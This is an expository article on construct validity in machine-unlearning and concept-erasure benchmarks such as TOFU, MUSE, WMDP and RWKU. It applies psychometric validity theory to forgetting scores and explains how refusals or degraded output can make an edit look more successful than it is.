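# Construct Validity in Benchmarks for Machine Unlearning and Concept Erasure

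## How unlearning and concept erasure are scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data, or of chosen knowledge, from a trained machine-learning model. Concept erasure is the attempt to edit an image generator so that it no longer produces a particular object, artistic style, person or kind of scene. Demand for these methods comes from European data-protection law, which gives individuals a right to have their data deleted, from lawsuits by writers and artists over copyrighted work in training sets, and from some developers who want a chatbot that cannot help anyone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted material would settle most such requests, but it takes too much computation to repeat for each one. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) puts the original training of Meta's language model Llama2-7b at more than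 184,000 GPU-hours, compared with about one for the paper's own edit.

Researchers cannot confirm that a fact is gone by inspecting the model, so they give the edited model a set of prompts and score its outputs. Whether such a score supports the conclusion "the model no longer has this knowledge" is a question of construct validity. In psychometrics, this is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of a property, called the construct, that the test cannot observe directly.

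### From request to score

To make a language model forget the Harry Potter books, which it can recite and discuss, an editing method changes its weights. Evaluators then ask the edited model questions about Harry Potter, which they hope it will fail, and questions about other things, where they hope for no change from the original model. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 for *Position*, a critique of language-model unlearning benchmarks, and found that 82% used this two-sided design.

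The thing to lose is the forget set and the thing to keep is the retain set. Both names do double duty in the literature, for training data and for test questions. In the formal definition they mean data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", state the definition this way. Let $D$ be the full training data, $F \subseteq D$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so training on a dataset $S$ gives a random draw $\Theta_S$ from a distribution over possible models. Write $\Theta'$ for the edited model and $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ for the distribution of a random model. Unlearning is exact when

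$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

that is, when editing produces the same distribution over models as training from the start without $F$. It is approximate, with tolerance $\tau$, when

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau$$

for some chosen distance between distributions. The distance may concern the weights themselves or only the models' behavior on some set of prompts. One popular choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. It requires that every possible outcome have nearly the same probability under editing as under retraining: at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as large, plus a small allowance $\delta$, in both directions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

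The retrained model $\Theta_R$ is the reference for how much an edited model should forget, which is seldom everything. A model that was never trained on the Harry Potter books may still have been trained on reviews of the films, and it will sometimes answer questions about the books correctly. An edited model that fails every question has therefore forgotten too much. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the goal of matching the retrained reference. Much of the literature also applies it to suppression, which means stopping a model from showing some content under given prompts, regardless of what the weights still encode.

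Researchers can build a retrained reference only if they control where the knowledge came from. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework that unites several benchmarks, divides the field this way. For TOFU and MUSE, researchers first teach a model the unwanted material by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training), so they can also train a reference model without it. For WMDP, RWKU and "Who's Harry Potter", they edit an off-the-shelf model whose original training is impractical to repeat.

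### TOFU: invented authors and a statistical test

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 fictional authors. They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each one from a seeded list of attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs. Without the seeds, GPT-4 kept producing authors born around 1975 whose titles were full of "tides" and "shadows". They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, a model could have learned about them only through fine-tuning, and a copy fine-tuned on just the remaining authors serves as the retrained reference.

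The simplest of TOFU's three measurements is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Another is ROUGE-L, which measures text overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L recall divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference answer. The F1 version also accounts for how much of the model's answer the sequence covers.

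One of TOFU's questions asks for the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro, and the reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". If a model gives the same sentence but replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance", it matches eight of the ten reference words in order, so its recall is 0.8 even though the answer is wrong. A model that correctly replies only "Historical Fiction" gets 0.2. The reply "I do not know the answer" gets 0.1 because it matches "the". Such incidental matches explain how Llama-2-7B, in the TOFU paper, averaged 0.364 on questions about the invented authors before it was fine-tuned on them. It averaged 0.985 afterward.

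The truth ratio is Maini and colleagues' own measure, and it gets around some of this. For a question $q$, GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same template. Then

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers do not lose merely by being long. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model trained on.

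In an invented example, a model assigns a per-token probability of 0.40 to the paraphrased right answer and 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 to the five wrong ones. The wrong answers average 0.08, so the truth ratio is 0.08/0.40 = 0.2, and the right answer is much more probable than the average wrong one. If an edit lowers the right answer to 0.10 and the wrong ones average 0.09, the ratio rises to 0.9, and the right answer is only slightly more probable.

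The ratio on one question cannot show whether a model has forgotten Carmen Montenegro, because a model never trained on facts about her also has some ratio on that question. Maini and colleagues therefore collect the ratios for every question in the forget set, once from the edited model and once from the retrained reference, and compare the two collections with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the two collections. Its p-value is TOFU's "forget quality". A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference between the edited model's ratios and the reference's.

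A high forget quality means only that the test failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing closeness. The test also becomes more sensitive as the number of questions grows. By the formula in the paper, a gap of about 0.10 is enough to reject sameness at the usual 5% level with 400 questions (20 authors), while 40 questions (2 authors) require a gap of about 0.30. Forget qualities therefore can't be compared directly across forget sets of different sizes. Even on the more lenient 40-question version, none of the four editing methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above 0.05.

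TOFU measures how well a model retains what it should keep by computing probability, ROUGE and truth ratio on each of three question sets: the invented authors the model should not forget, real authors, and general facts about the world. "Model utility" is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, rescaled so that higher is better, so a single value near zero makes the whole score low.

### MUSE: text overlap and membership inference

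*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text instead of invented text. One half of the benchmark uses BBC news articles from after August 2023, too late for Llama-2 to have seen them. The other half uses the Harry Potter books and a base model that was not trained on them. Like TOFU, *MUSE* fine-tunes one copy of the model on everything and another on the retain set only.

The verbatim memory test gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the real one by ROUGE-L F1. The knowledge test uses questions that GPT-4 wrote from the passages and also scores the answers by ROUGE. On the news data, the original model scored 58.4 out of 100 for verbatim text and 63.9 for knowledge, and the retrained reference scored 20.8 and 33.1. Gradient ascent, the simplest editing method, scored 0.0 on both. By the definition above, these scores miss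 the target because they are below those of the retrained reference, though Lee and colleagues count such results as excellent forgetting. The gradient ascent model also scored 0.0 on questions it should still have been able to answer.

Their remaining forget measure goes after a different kind of trace. Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a given example was in its training data. Models usually find text they have trained on less surprising than fresh text. The attack in MUSE, called Min-K% Prob, looks at the least expected tokens of a passage and checks how unexpected they were. Lee and colleagues run it on forget passages and on comparable hold-out passages that no version of the model has seen, and summarize the result as an AUC. In their convention the AUC is the chance that a random forget passage surprises the model more than a random hold-out passage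 does. A value of 0.5 means that the attack cannot separate the two. The score compares the edited model with the reference:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\text{edited}) - \text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\text{AUC}(\text{retrained})}.$$

On the news data, the retrained reference had an AUC of 0.47. The original model's AUC was close to 0 because it assigned nearly every forget passage a higher probability than the hold-out text, and its PrivLeak was −99.8%. An edit can also push PrivLeak too high, by making the forget passages so improbable that they stand out. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%. PrivLeak is the only forget measure in MUSE that penalizes too much forgetting.

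The benchmark's six criteria also include performance on the retain set, the effect of larger forget sets, and the effect of several unlearning requests in a row.

### Three tests without a retrained reference

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for dangerous knowledge with four-choice questions that experts wrote on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while other descriptions of the benchmark give 3,668. Publishing questions about the dangerous material itself would have helped attackers, so the experts asked about its precursors, neighbors and components. To check this substitution, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to release. The models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after editing.

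The forgetting score is the model's accuracy, where its answer is the option letter it gives the highest probability. Random guessing yields 25%. Li and colleagues' own method lowered the biosecurity accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Chance level is used as the reference instead of a retrained model because no identifiable set of documents corresponds to "hazardous knowledge". This reference is convenient but not obviously right, since a model trained without any papers on pathogens could still beat 25% by using general biology and ruling out some options.

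Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, chose 200 famous people as targets. An editing method receives the name, a short description and the original model, but no forget or retain texts. One workaround is to have the model write about the person and then train it on its own output. The 13,131 forget probes are fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, and questions that use one of nine adversarial techniques, such as role play, a hint, or a switch to French, German or Spanish. *RWKU* scores answers by ROUGE-L recall, and lower is better. Jin and colleagues kept only probes that Llama 3 8B could already answer, so for that model, a low score cannot be due to facts it never knew.

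A further 11,379 probes cover neighboring facts. A model that has unlearned Stephen King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Scores can differ widely between types of probe. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to say it did not know, its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

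Eldan and Russinovich's test for Harry Potter is the oldest of the five. They gave the edited model 300 prompts based on passages of the books and had GPT-4 sort the completions into four grades, from explicit names and details down to no familiarity. The "familiarity" score counts only the top two grades and weights the top grade five times as heavily as the second. It fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after the edit. A second score, based on the probability of next words that would reveal knowledge of the books, fell from 0.244 to 0.006 on 30 prompts.

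GPT-4 is the judge here, the part of a test that determines whether an output still contains the target. The judge is ROUGE in MUSE and RWKU, and the answer key in WMDP.

| Test | What should go | Forgetting score | What should stay | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | p-value on truth ratios | Other invented authors, real authors, world facts | Retrained reference |
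| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | ROUGE and PrivLeak | Other news articles or a Harry Potter fan wiki | Retrained reference |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy | MMLU and a test of conversation | Chance, 25% |
| RWKU | Famous people | ROUGE-L recall | Neighboring facts, reasoning, truthfulness, fluency | As low as possible |
| Who's Harry Potter | The Harry Potter books | Familiarity graded by GPT-4 | Common-sense and reading benchmarks | As low as possible |

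### Scoring an image generator

A request for concept erasure is a short phrase, not a list of items to delete. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that a generator learns nudity or an artist's style from a large and unknown part of its training images. There is therefore no list to use as $F$ in the formulas above.

To compute the standard-prompt score, the evaluator writes prompts that name the target, such as "a photo of a church" or "Art by" followed by an artist's name, generates several images for each, and runs a classifier on them. The score is the percentage of images in which the classifier detects the target, so detecting a church in 30 of 500 images gives a score of 6%. Nudity tends to appear even when the prompt doesn't request it, so evaluators usually test for it with I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend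 to produce inappropriate images even though many of the prompts mention nothing explicit.

Gandikota and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through two versions of the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Version 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, still produced 417. The two versions differ in more than their training data, so 2.0 is not a clean retrained reference. But it is about the closest one available for nudity, and its count is well above zero.

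Evaluations in this literature commonly use five types of automated image checks. NudeNet is an open-source detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each a label and a confidence value. The evaluator chooses which labels count and sets the confidence threshold. Q16 classifies whole images as appropriate or inappropriate, so it covers violence and gore as well as nudity. For objects, evaluators mostly use a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and check whether its top prediction is the erased category. Style classifiers are trained on pictures labeled by artist or school. A celebrity detector matches faces against a list of famous people.

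Some studies use human raters instead. Gandikota and colleagues showed participants five real works by an artist and another image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the image was to the works.

Two more numbers describe what should survive the edit, usually measured on images made from everyday captions. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a batch of generated images with a batch of reference images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of numerical features, and the formula compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two batches:

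$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. The CLIP score measures how well each image fits its prompt, which FID does not. CLIP is a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a common space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's, often multiplied by 100, with higher scores being better.

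### How the editing methods work

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update, so each step makes the forget data less probable. Used alone, it tends to severely damage the model, so common variants add either ordinary training on the retain set (gradient difference) or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set (KL minimization).

Preference-based methods adapt the training that teaches chatbots which of two answers people prefer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget text as a disliked answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also supplies a preferred answer, such as a made-up fact. A simpler related method trains the model to reply "I do not know".

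Representation scrambling changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Li and colleagues' method, CUT, pushes the activations for hazardous text in the direction from "You are an expert at [topic]" to "You are a novice at [topic]", while holding the activations for harmless text in place. Its better-known successor, RMU, pushes the activations for hazardous text in a random direction instead.

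Two other approaches from the MUSE comparison fit none of these families. The task-vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Eldan and Russinovich's method trains the model to continue the original text with generic substitutes, so that it no longer continues "Harry Potter studies" with "magic".

Cross-attention editing is used on image generators, whose cross-attention layers let the words of the prompt influence the image. Gandikota and colleagues' method ESD changes what the generator predicts when given the target's name, so that the name steers the image away from the target. ESD-x alters only the cross-attention layers and acts mainly when the prompt contains the name. ESD-u alters the other layers and removes the concept more broadly, but it also degrades similar styles somewhat. Other methods of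 this kind calculate new cross-attention weights directly, so that the target's name has the effect of a neutral word.

### What the benchmark builders warned

Li and colleagues wrote that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". Multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks, and a static list cannot cover new threats. They also limited their claims to models used through a company's servers, since anyone who can download the weights can put the removed knowledge back.

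Maini and colleagues found a flaw in forget quality, their main score. A model that outputs gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally tiny probabilities. Its truth ratios can then resemble those of a model never trained on the author profiles, so it gets a high forget quality score. They therefore interpret forget quality only alongside model utility, on which such a model scores poorly. They add that TOFU tests only the forgetting of knowledge learned in fine-tuning, and only of entire people rather than single facts about them.

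Eldan and Russinovich thought their prompts might miss "more adversarial means of extracting information", and suspected that the books' many peculiar names had made them easier to unlearn than a textbook would be. GPT-4 had also graded completions inaccurately, so they read the final model's completions themselves. They found a few leaks. For example, the edited model still answered "Mudblood" when asked for the wizarding world's insult for people of non-magical parentage. They then released the model and invited others to look for more leaks.

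Thaker and colleagues compared these three warnings and examined how later papers had used the benchmarks. Several papers based their claims of success only on WMDP, and most cited the scores without mentioning the warnings.

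## What construct validity demands of a forgetting score

The benchmark builders' warnings all concern the step from a score to a conclusion about the model. Psychologists have worked on this step since the 1950s because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Evaluators likewise cannot tell from a model's weights whether it knows who wrote *The Shining*. Most of the psychologists' methods carry over to unlearning, but they require the people who use a test to agree on what it should measure, and in unlearning those people often disagree.

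### A network of expected relations

Some tests need little theory. An employer who uses a block puzzle to pick workers only has to check that high scorers turn out to be good at the job. A spelling test is sound if its words fairly sample the words students ought to know. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses tests that have neither an outside criterion nor an agreed pool of items to define what they should measure. For these, the tester has to postulate an attribute, the construct, and argue that it accounts for the scores.

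They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The tester can use X to predict sweating without interpreting it. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. So the tester checks what else X correlates with. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because a test of ambition should have correlated with vocational aim.

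Cronbach and Meehl called the set of such expectations a nomological network. It consists of laws, exact or statistical, that connect constructs to observations and to one another. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve something observable.

Unlearning researchers could write down a network of this kind. A model that has unlearned the Harry Potter books should fail questions about them in French as well as in English. On four-option questions, it should choose the right answer no more often than a model never trained on the books. It should need about as much training as that model to learn the books. It should still answer correctly when asked who wrote *Bleak House*. A model that meets only the expectation about English questions satisfies very little of the network. If two measures that should agree do not, though, either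 measure could be faulty, or the idea of the construct could be wrong.

One of Cronbach and Meehl's validity checks fits unlearning unusually well. When coaching raises pupils' scores on a mental test, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if their schoolwork also improves. If only the scores improve, the test measures little more than skill at taking it. An unlearning edit is like coaching, except that it aims to lower the score. If the score falls but the model still gives the same facts in answer to other prompts, the benchmark has measured the edit's effect on answers to the benchmark's prompts rather than the loss of the facts.

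They also wanted to estimate the share of the variation in scores that is due to the construct, instead of giving a yes-or-no judgment of validity. For example, suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then $0.60^2 = 36\%$ is a tentative lower bound for the share that does. The true share lies between 36% and 84%, and further studies can narrow the range.

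Few psychologists have followed this advice. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that they seldom quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Unlearning researchers would be borrowing a standard that psychologists themselves often fail to meet.

### Several traits, several methods

Two tests can agree simply because they use the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can affect the score. To separate their effects, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

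A 1934 example they reanalyze shows how badly this can turn out. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. For the other three traits, the correlation between the two methods was between 0.10 and 0.16. The whole table suggests that the raters applied a general impression of each child to every question, but someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that polite children are honest.

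Campbell and Fiske ask for convergent validity, which means that measures of the same trait by different methods correlate substantially. They also ask for discriminant validity, which means that these correlations are higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method, and preferably higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among traits should also be similar across methods. The approach is still used, and Marsh et al. have extended it with latent correlations, which estimate how closely two measures would agree without random error. That correction would matter for the 1934 data, where the word-association scores were very unreliable.

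In an unlearning version of the table, evaluators might take many edited models and score each on the Harry Potter books and on European geography, using both text overlap (ROUGE) and multiple choice for each topic. If the two Potter scores correlated at 0.3 and the two overlap scores at 0.8, the overlap scores would reflect how a model writes its answers, such as their length or whether they form sentences, more than what it knows about Potter.

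The usual two-sided design already supplies part of such a table. Li and colleagues' edit brought Zephyr-7B close to chance on WMDP's biosecurity questions but hardly changed its score on MMLU. This is decent discriminant evidence because both tests are multiple choice, so the edit had not simply made the model bad at that format. Convergent evidence would require testing for the same hazardous knowledge by a different method, and WMDP uses only multiple choice.

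### Two ways for a score to mislead

Most later writers use the vocabulary of Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same score can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one.

He named two threats and thought both were present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, a test of whether a model has forgotten Stephen King covers too little of what the model should lose if it asks about his novels but not his life. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. It may make a test too hard for some test-takers, as when a history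 exam demands advanced reading skills. It may also make a test too easy, as when some readers already know the passage in a comprehension test.

Because a low forgetting score counts as a success, irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness bias the verdict in the opposite direction from a school exam. Irrelevant difficulty makes the edit look more successful than it is. For example, a model that has started refusing, or that no longer writes sentences, fails questions whose answers it may still encode. Irrelevant easiness makes the edit look less successful, as when a model gets partial credit in TOFU for repeating the words of the question. A benchmark can contain both, and their effects may not cancel out.

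Messick warned that people will disagree about which variance is irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics adds irrelevant variance to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the construct if the test is of "mathematical power", which an American teachers' council defined to include communication. Refusals likewise contaminate a measure of what a model knows, but they may be the right thing to measure for a company that only wants its chatbot to avoid a subject.

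Messick thought that correlations between tests had received too much attention as evidence of validity. He expected more from studies of how scores respond to experimental treatments, and perhaps most from direct study of the processes that produce a response. To study those processes, a psychologist may have to ask people to think aloud, whereas a researcher with access to a model's weights can record every intermediate value the model computes.

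### A chain of inferences, and a rival view

Messick's framework is hard to turn into a plan of work. The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed a more practical approach, which is to write out the reasoning that leads from a test performance to a decision and then check each step. This reasoning usually has four inferences, called scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

Suppose a developer cites a near-chance score on WMDP as a reason to release a model. The scoring inference treats the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer and the answer key as correct. Generalization extends the result from these questions to all questions of the same kind. Extrapolation extends it from multiple-choice questions about knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge to how much the model could help someone trying to make a pathogen. The decision inference uses that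 conclusion to justify releasing the model, and it depends on who will have access and how much risk is acceptable.

Kane and two co-authors advised putting the most effort into the weakest link in an argument, since the argument is only as strong as that link. WMDP already has thousands of questions, so adding another thousand would make the score a little more precise but would not strengthen the extrapolation.

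Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected most of this framework in 2004. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. In their view, correlations with other tests are at best a sign of validity, and the consequences of using a test, which Messick counted as part of its validity, are a separate matter.

This standard is hard to meet in psychology, where nobody can raise a person's openness to experience by two points and leave everything else alone. Unlearning researchers can train one model with a set of facts and another without it, then check whether the score tracks the difference. But the requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet than it looks. A model might recite a passage of Harry Potter but fail a question about it, then choose the right answer from four options. If "knowing the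 books" is several loosely related abilities, no single number measures it in Borsboom's sense, and evaluators would need a separate test for each ability.

In Cronbach and Meehl's approach, researchers collect many metrics and test whether they relate to one another as theory predicts. In Borsboom's, they vary the knowledge itself and test whether the score changes with it. A forgetting score that passed only one of these tests would still be open to doubt.

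### One factor behind several metrics

The idea that several metrics reflect the same hidden knowledge has a simple mathematical form. Let $K_i$ be how much model $i$ knows about the target, and let $s_{ij}$ be its score on metric $j$, with higher scores for more apparent knowledge. The one-factor model is

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j K_i + e_{ij}.$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is the strength with which metric $j$ responds to knowledge, and $e_{ij}$ collects everything else that affects the score. Put knowledge and all the scores on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that the errors are unrelated to knowledge and to one another. Then $\lambda_j^2$ is the share of metric $j$'s variance that is due to knowledge, which is the number Cronbach and Meehl wanted, and the correlation between any two metrics is

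$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k.$$

If the metrics all measure the same knowledge, they should all correlate, and those with the highest loadings should correlate most. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for overlap on ordinary questions, 0.8 for overlap on fill-in-the-blank sentences, 0.5 for multiple-choice accuracy and 0.6 for the probability of the right answer. The two overlap scores should then correlate at $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Multiple-choice accuracy and probability should correlate at only 0.30, even though they measure the same knowledge.

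With four metrics the model can also fail, which is what makes it useful. It requires that

$$r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23},$$

because each product equals $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. In the example, all three come to 0.216. Now suppose that some of the edits teach a model to refuse. Refusals pull both overlap scores down together, whatever the model knows, and the correlation between them rises from 0.72 to 0.85, say. The first product becomes $0.85 \times 0.30 = 0.255$ while the others stay at 0.216. The mismatch indicates that the two overlap scores share something besides knowledge.

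A good fit would not prove that the common factor is knowledge of the target. In MUSE, gradient ascent wiped out the answers the model should have kept along with those it should have lost. When edits range from mild to ruinous, every metric falls as the damage grows, so the common factor could be general damage. Evaluators can check by adding measures of knowledge that should survive. If those measures load on the factor as heavily as the forgetting metrics do, the factor is not specific to the target.

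Some published scores also do not fit the equation. TOFU's forget quality measures closeness to a reference, so it drops if the model forgets too little or too much. An overlap score measures how often the right words appear. The correlation between the two could be positive, negative or near zero, depending on which edits the researcher collected, so a single factor for "forgetting" cannot represent both.

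### Construct validity reaches AI evaluation

Writers on AI evaluation have used these ideas mostly to question claims about what models can do. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot. Success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable support for the claim that a system can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker support for the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

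They do not conclude that a benchmark is worthless if it fails to capture its construct, since it may still support a narrower claim. On WMDP, for example, the claim that a model answers the benchmark's questions at close to chance needs almost no defense beyond the score. Claiming that the model would do as badly on other multiple-choice questions about biosecurity requires an argument about sampling, and claiming that it no longer has the hazardous knowledge requires most of Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network.

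In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how far benchmark builders meet such standards. They screened 46,114 papers from six major machine-learning and language-processing conferences, using keywords, a model and manual review, and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then coded the selected papers. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, a rough check on convergence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

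Exact matching supplied at least part of the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 17.1% used a language model as judge. The benchmarks often sampled for convenience, and 12.3% took items only from datasets that were easy to get, while 17.1% drew at least some items at random from a defined set. These percentages are approximate because, where two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

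Bean and colleagues did not report on unlearning separately. By their criteria, TOFU is better than most benchmarks, because Maini and colleagues defined success against a reference model and built a statistical test into the score. Other parts of their advice are harder to apply to forgetting tests. They urge benchmark builders to measure "only the phenomenon" by testing separately for the other skills a task requires. For a forgetting benchmark, this would mean measuring how often a model refuses or produces nonsense separately from how often it gives wrong answers.

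In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025), who also co-wrote the review, extends the one-factor model to several hidden capabilities. The equation becomes $x = Lf + e$, where $x$ is the list of a model's benchmark scores, $f$ is the list of its capabilities, and $L$ is the table of loadings. Two benchmarks that measure mathematics should both load on the mathematics factor, and a benchmark that measures something else should load on it less.

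Kearns fitted the model to public results on 19 hard reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and had the largest loading on 15 of them. It also rose with the tested model's parameter count, so it was in good part a proxy for size, not purely a measure of general capability.

His remedy is to let size influence the capabilities and to relate capabilities to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor then splits into three factors that explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. A version with the curve but no term for size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. All three factors still correlate with size. His model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than the best existing method, but the difference was well within chance ($p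 = 0.64$).

Kearns explains the danger more clearly than he explains how to avoid it. An unlearning study would probably find edit strength where he found model size, for the reason that gradient ascent illustrates. It would also inherit a statistical problem he raises. Factor analysis treats the models as a sample from a population, and it is doubtful that language models form one, because companies release the models that do well and the field changes quickly. Edited models are an even odder sample, since many are variants of the same few originals.

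### Which construct?

Cronbach and Meehl described a kind of dispute about validity that data cannot settle. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. If a test turns out to pick up repressed hostility, the second psychologist will count that in the test's favor and the first will count it against the test. They concluded that test users must accept substantially the same theoretical network before anyone can validate the test publicly.

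"Unlearning" is in much the same state, as Yoon and colleagues argue. They sort the literature by the goal of each group of methods. Influence removal aims to match the retrained reference. Suppression, a term they use more narrowly than is common, lowers the probability of chosen outputs, as gradient ascent and NPO do. Obfuscation makes the model's answers about a topic confused or uninformative, usually by scrambling its activations, as RMU does. Editing replaces what the model asserts with something else, as in Eldan and Russinovich's generic substitutes for Harry Potter terms. Refusal trains the model to answer that it does not know. Some systems leave the weights alone and filter the inputs or outputs, and even the crudest version, a keyword filter, is enough to solve TOFU. The categories overlap, and one system may combine several.

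These aims call for different answers when an edited model is asked which Hogwarts house Harry Potter belongs to. After successful influence removal, the model might well say "Gryffindor", since reviews of the films are still in its training data. Suppression succeeds if the model says almost anything else. Under obfuscation the answer should be vague or garbled, under editing it should be a fluent substitute, and under refusal it should be "I do not know". A benchmark that marks "Gryffindor" as a failure is therefore measuring one of the other constructs rather than influence removal, even if its builders did not intend that choice.

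All of these aims except influence removal depend on somebody's policy. To "forget Stephen King" may mean dropping his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, the training data don't determine whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Influence removal doesn't require such a decision, because its forget set is a definite list of documents and the retrained model shows the effect of deleting them.

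### A perfect score for refusing

Overlap scores show what happens when evaluators leave the construct unstated. In the earlier TOFU question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, an edited model's reply of "Sorry, I can't help" shares no word with the reference answer, so its ROUGE-L recall is 0, which is the best possible score if lower is better.

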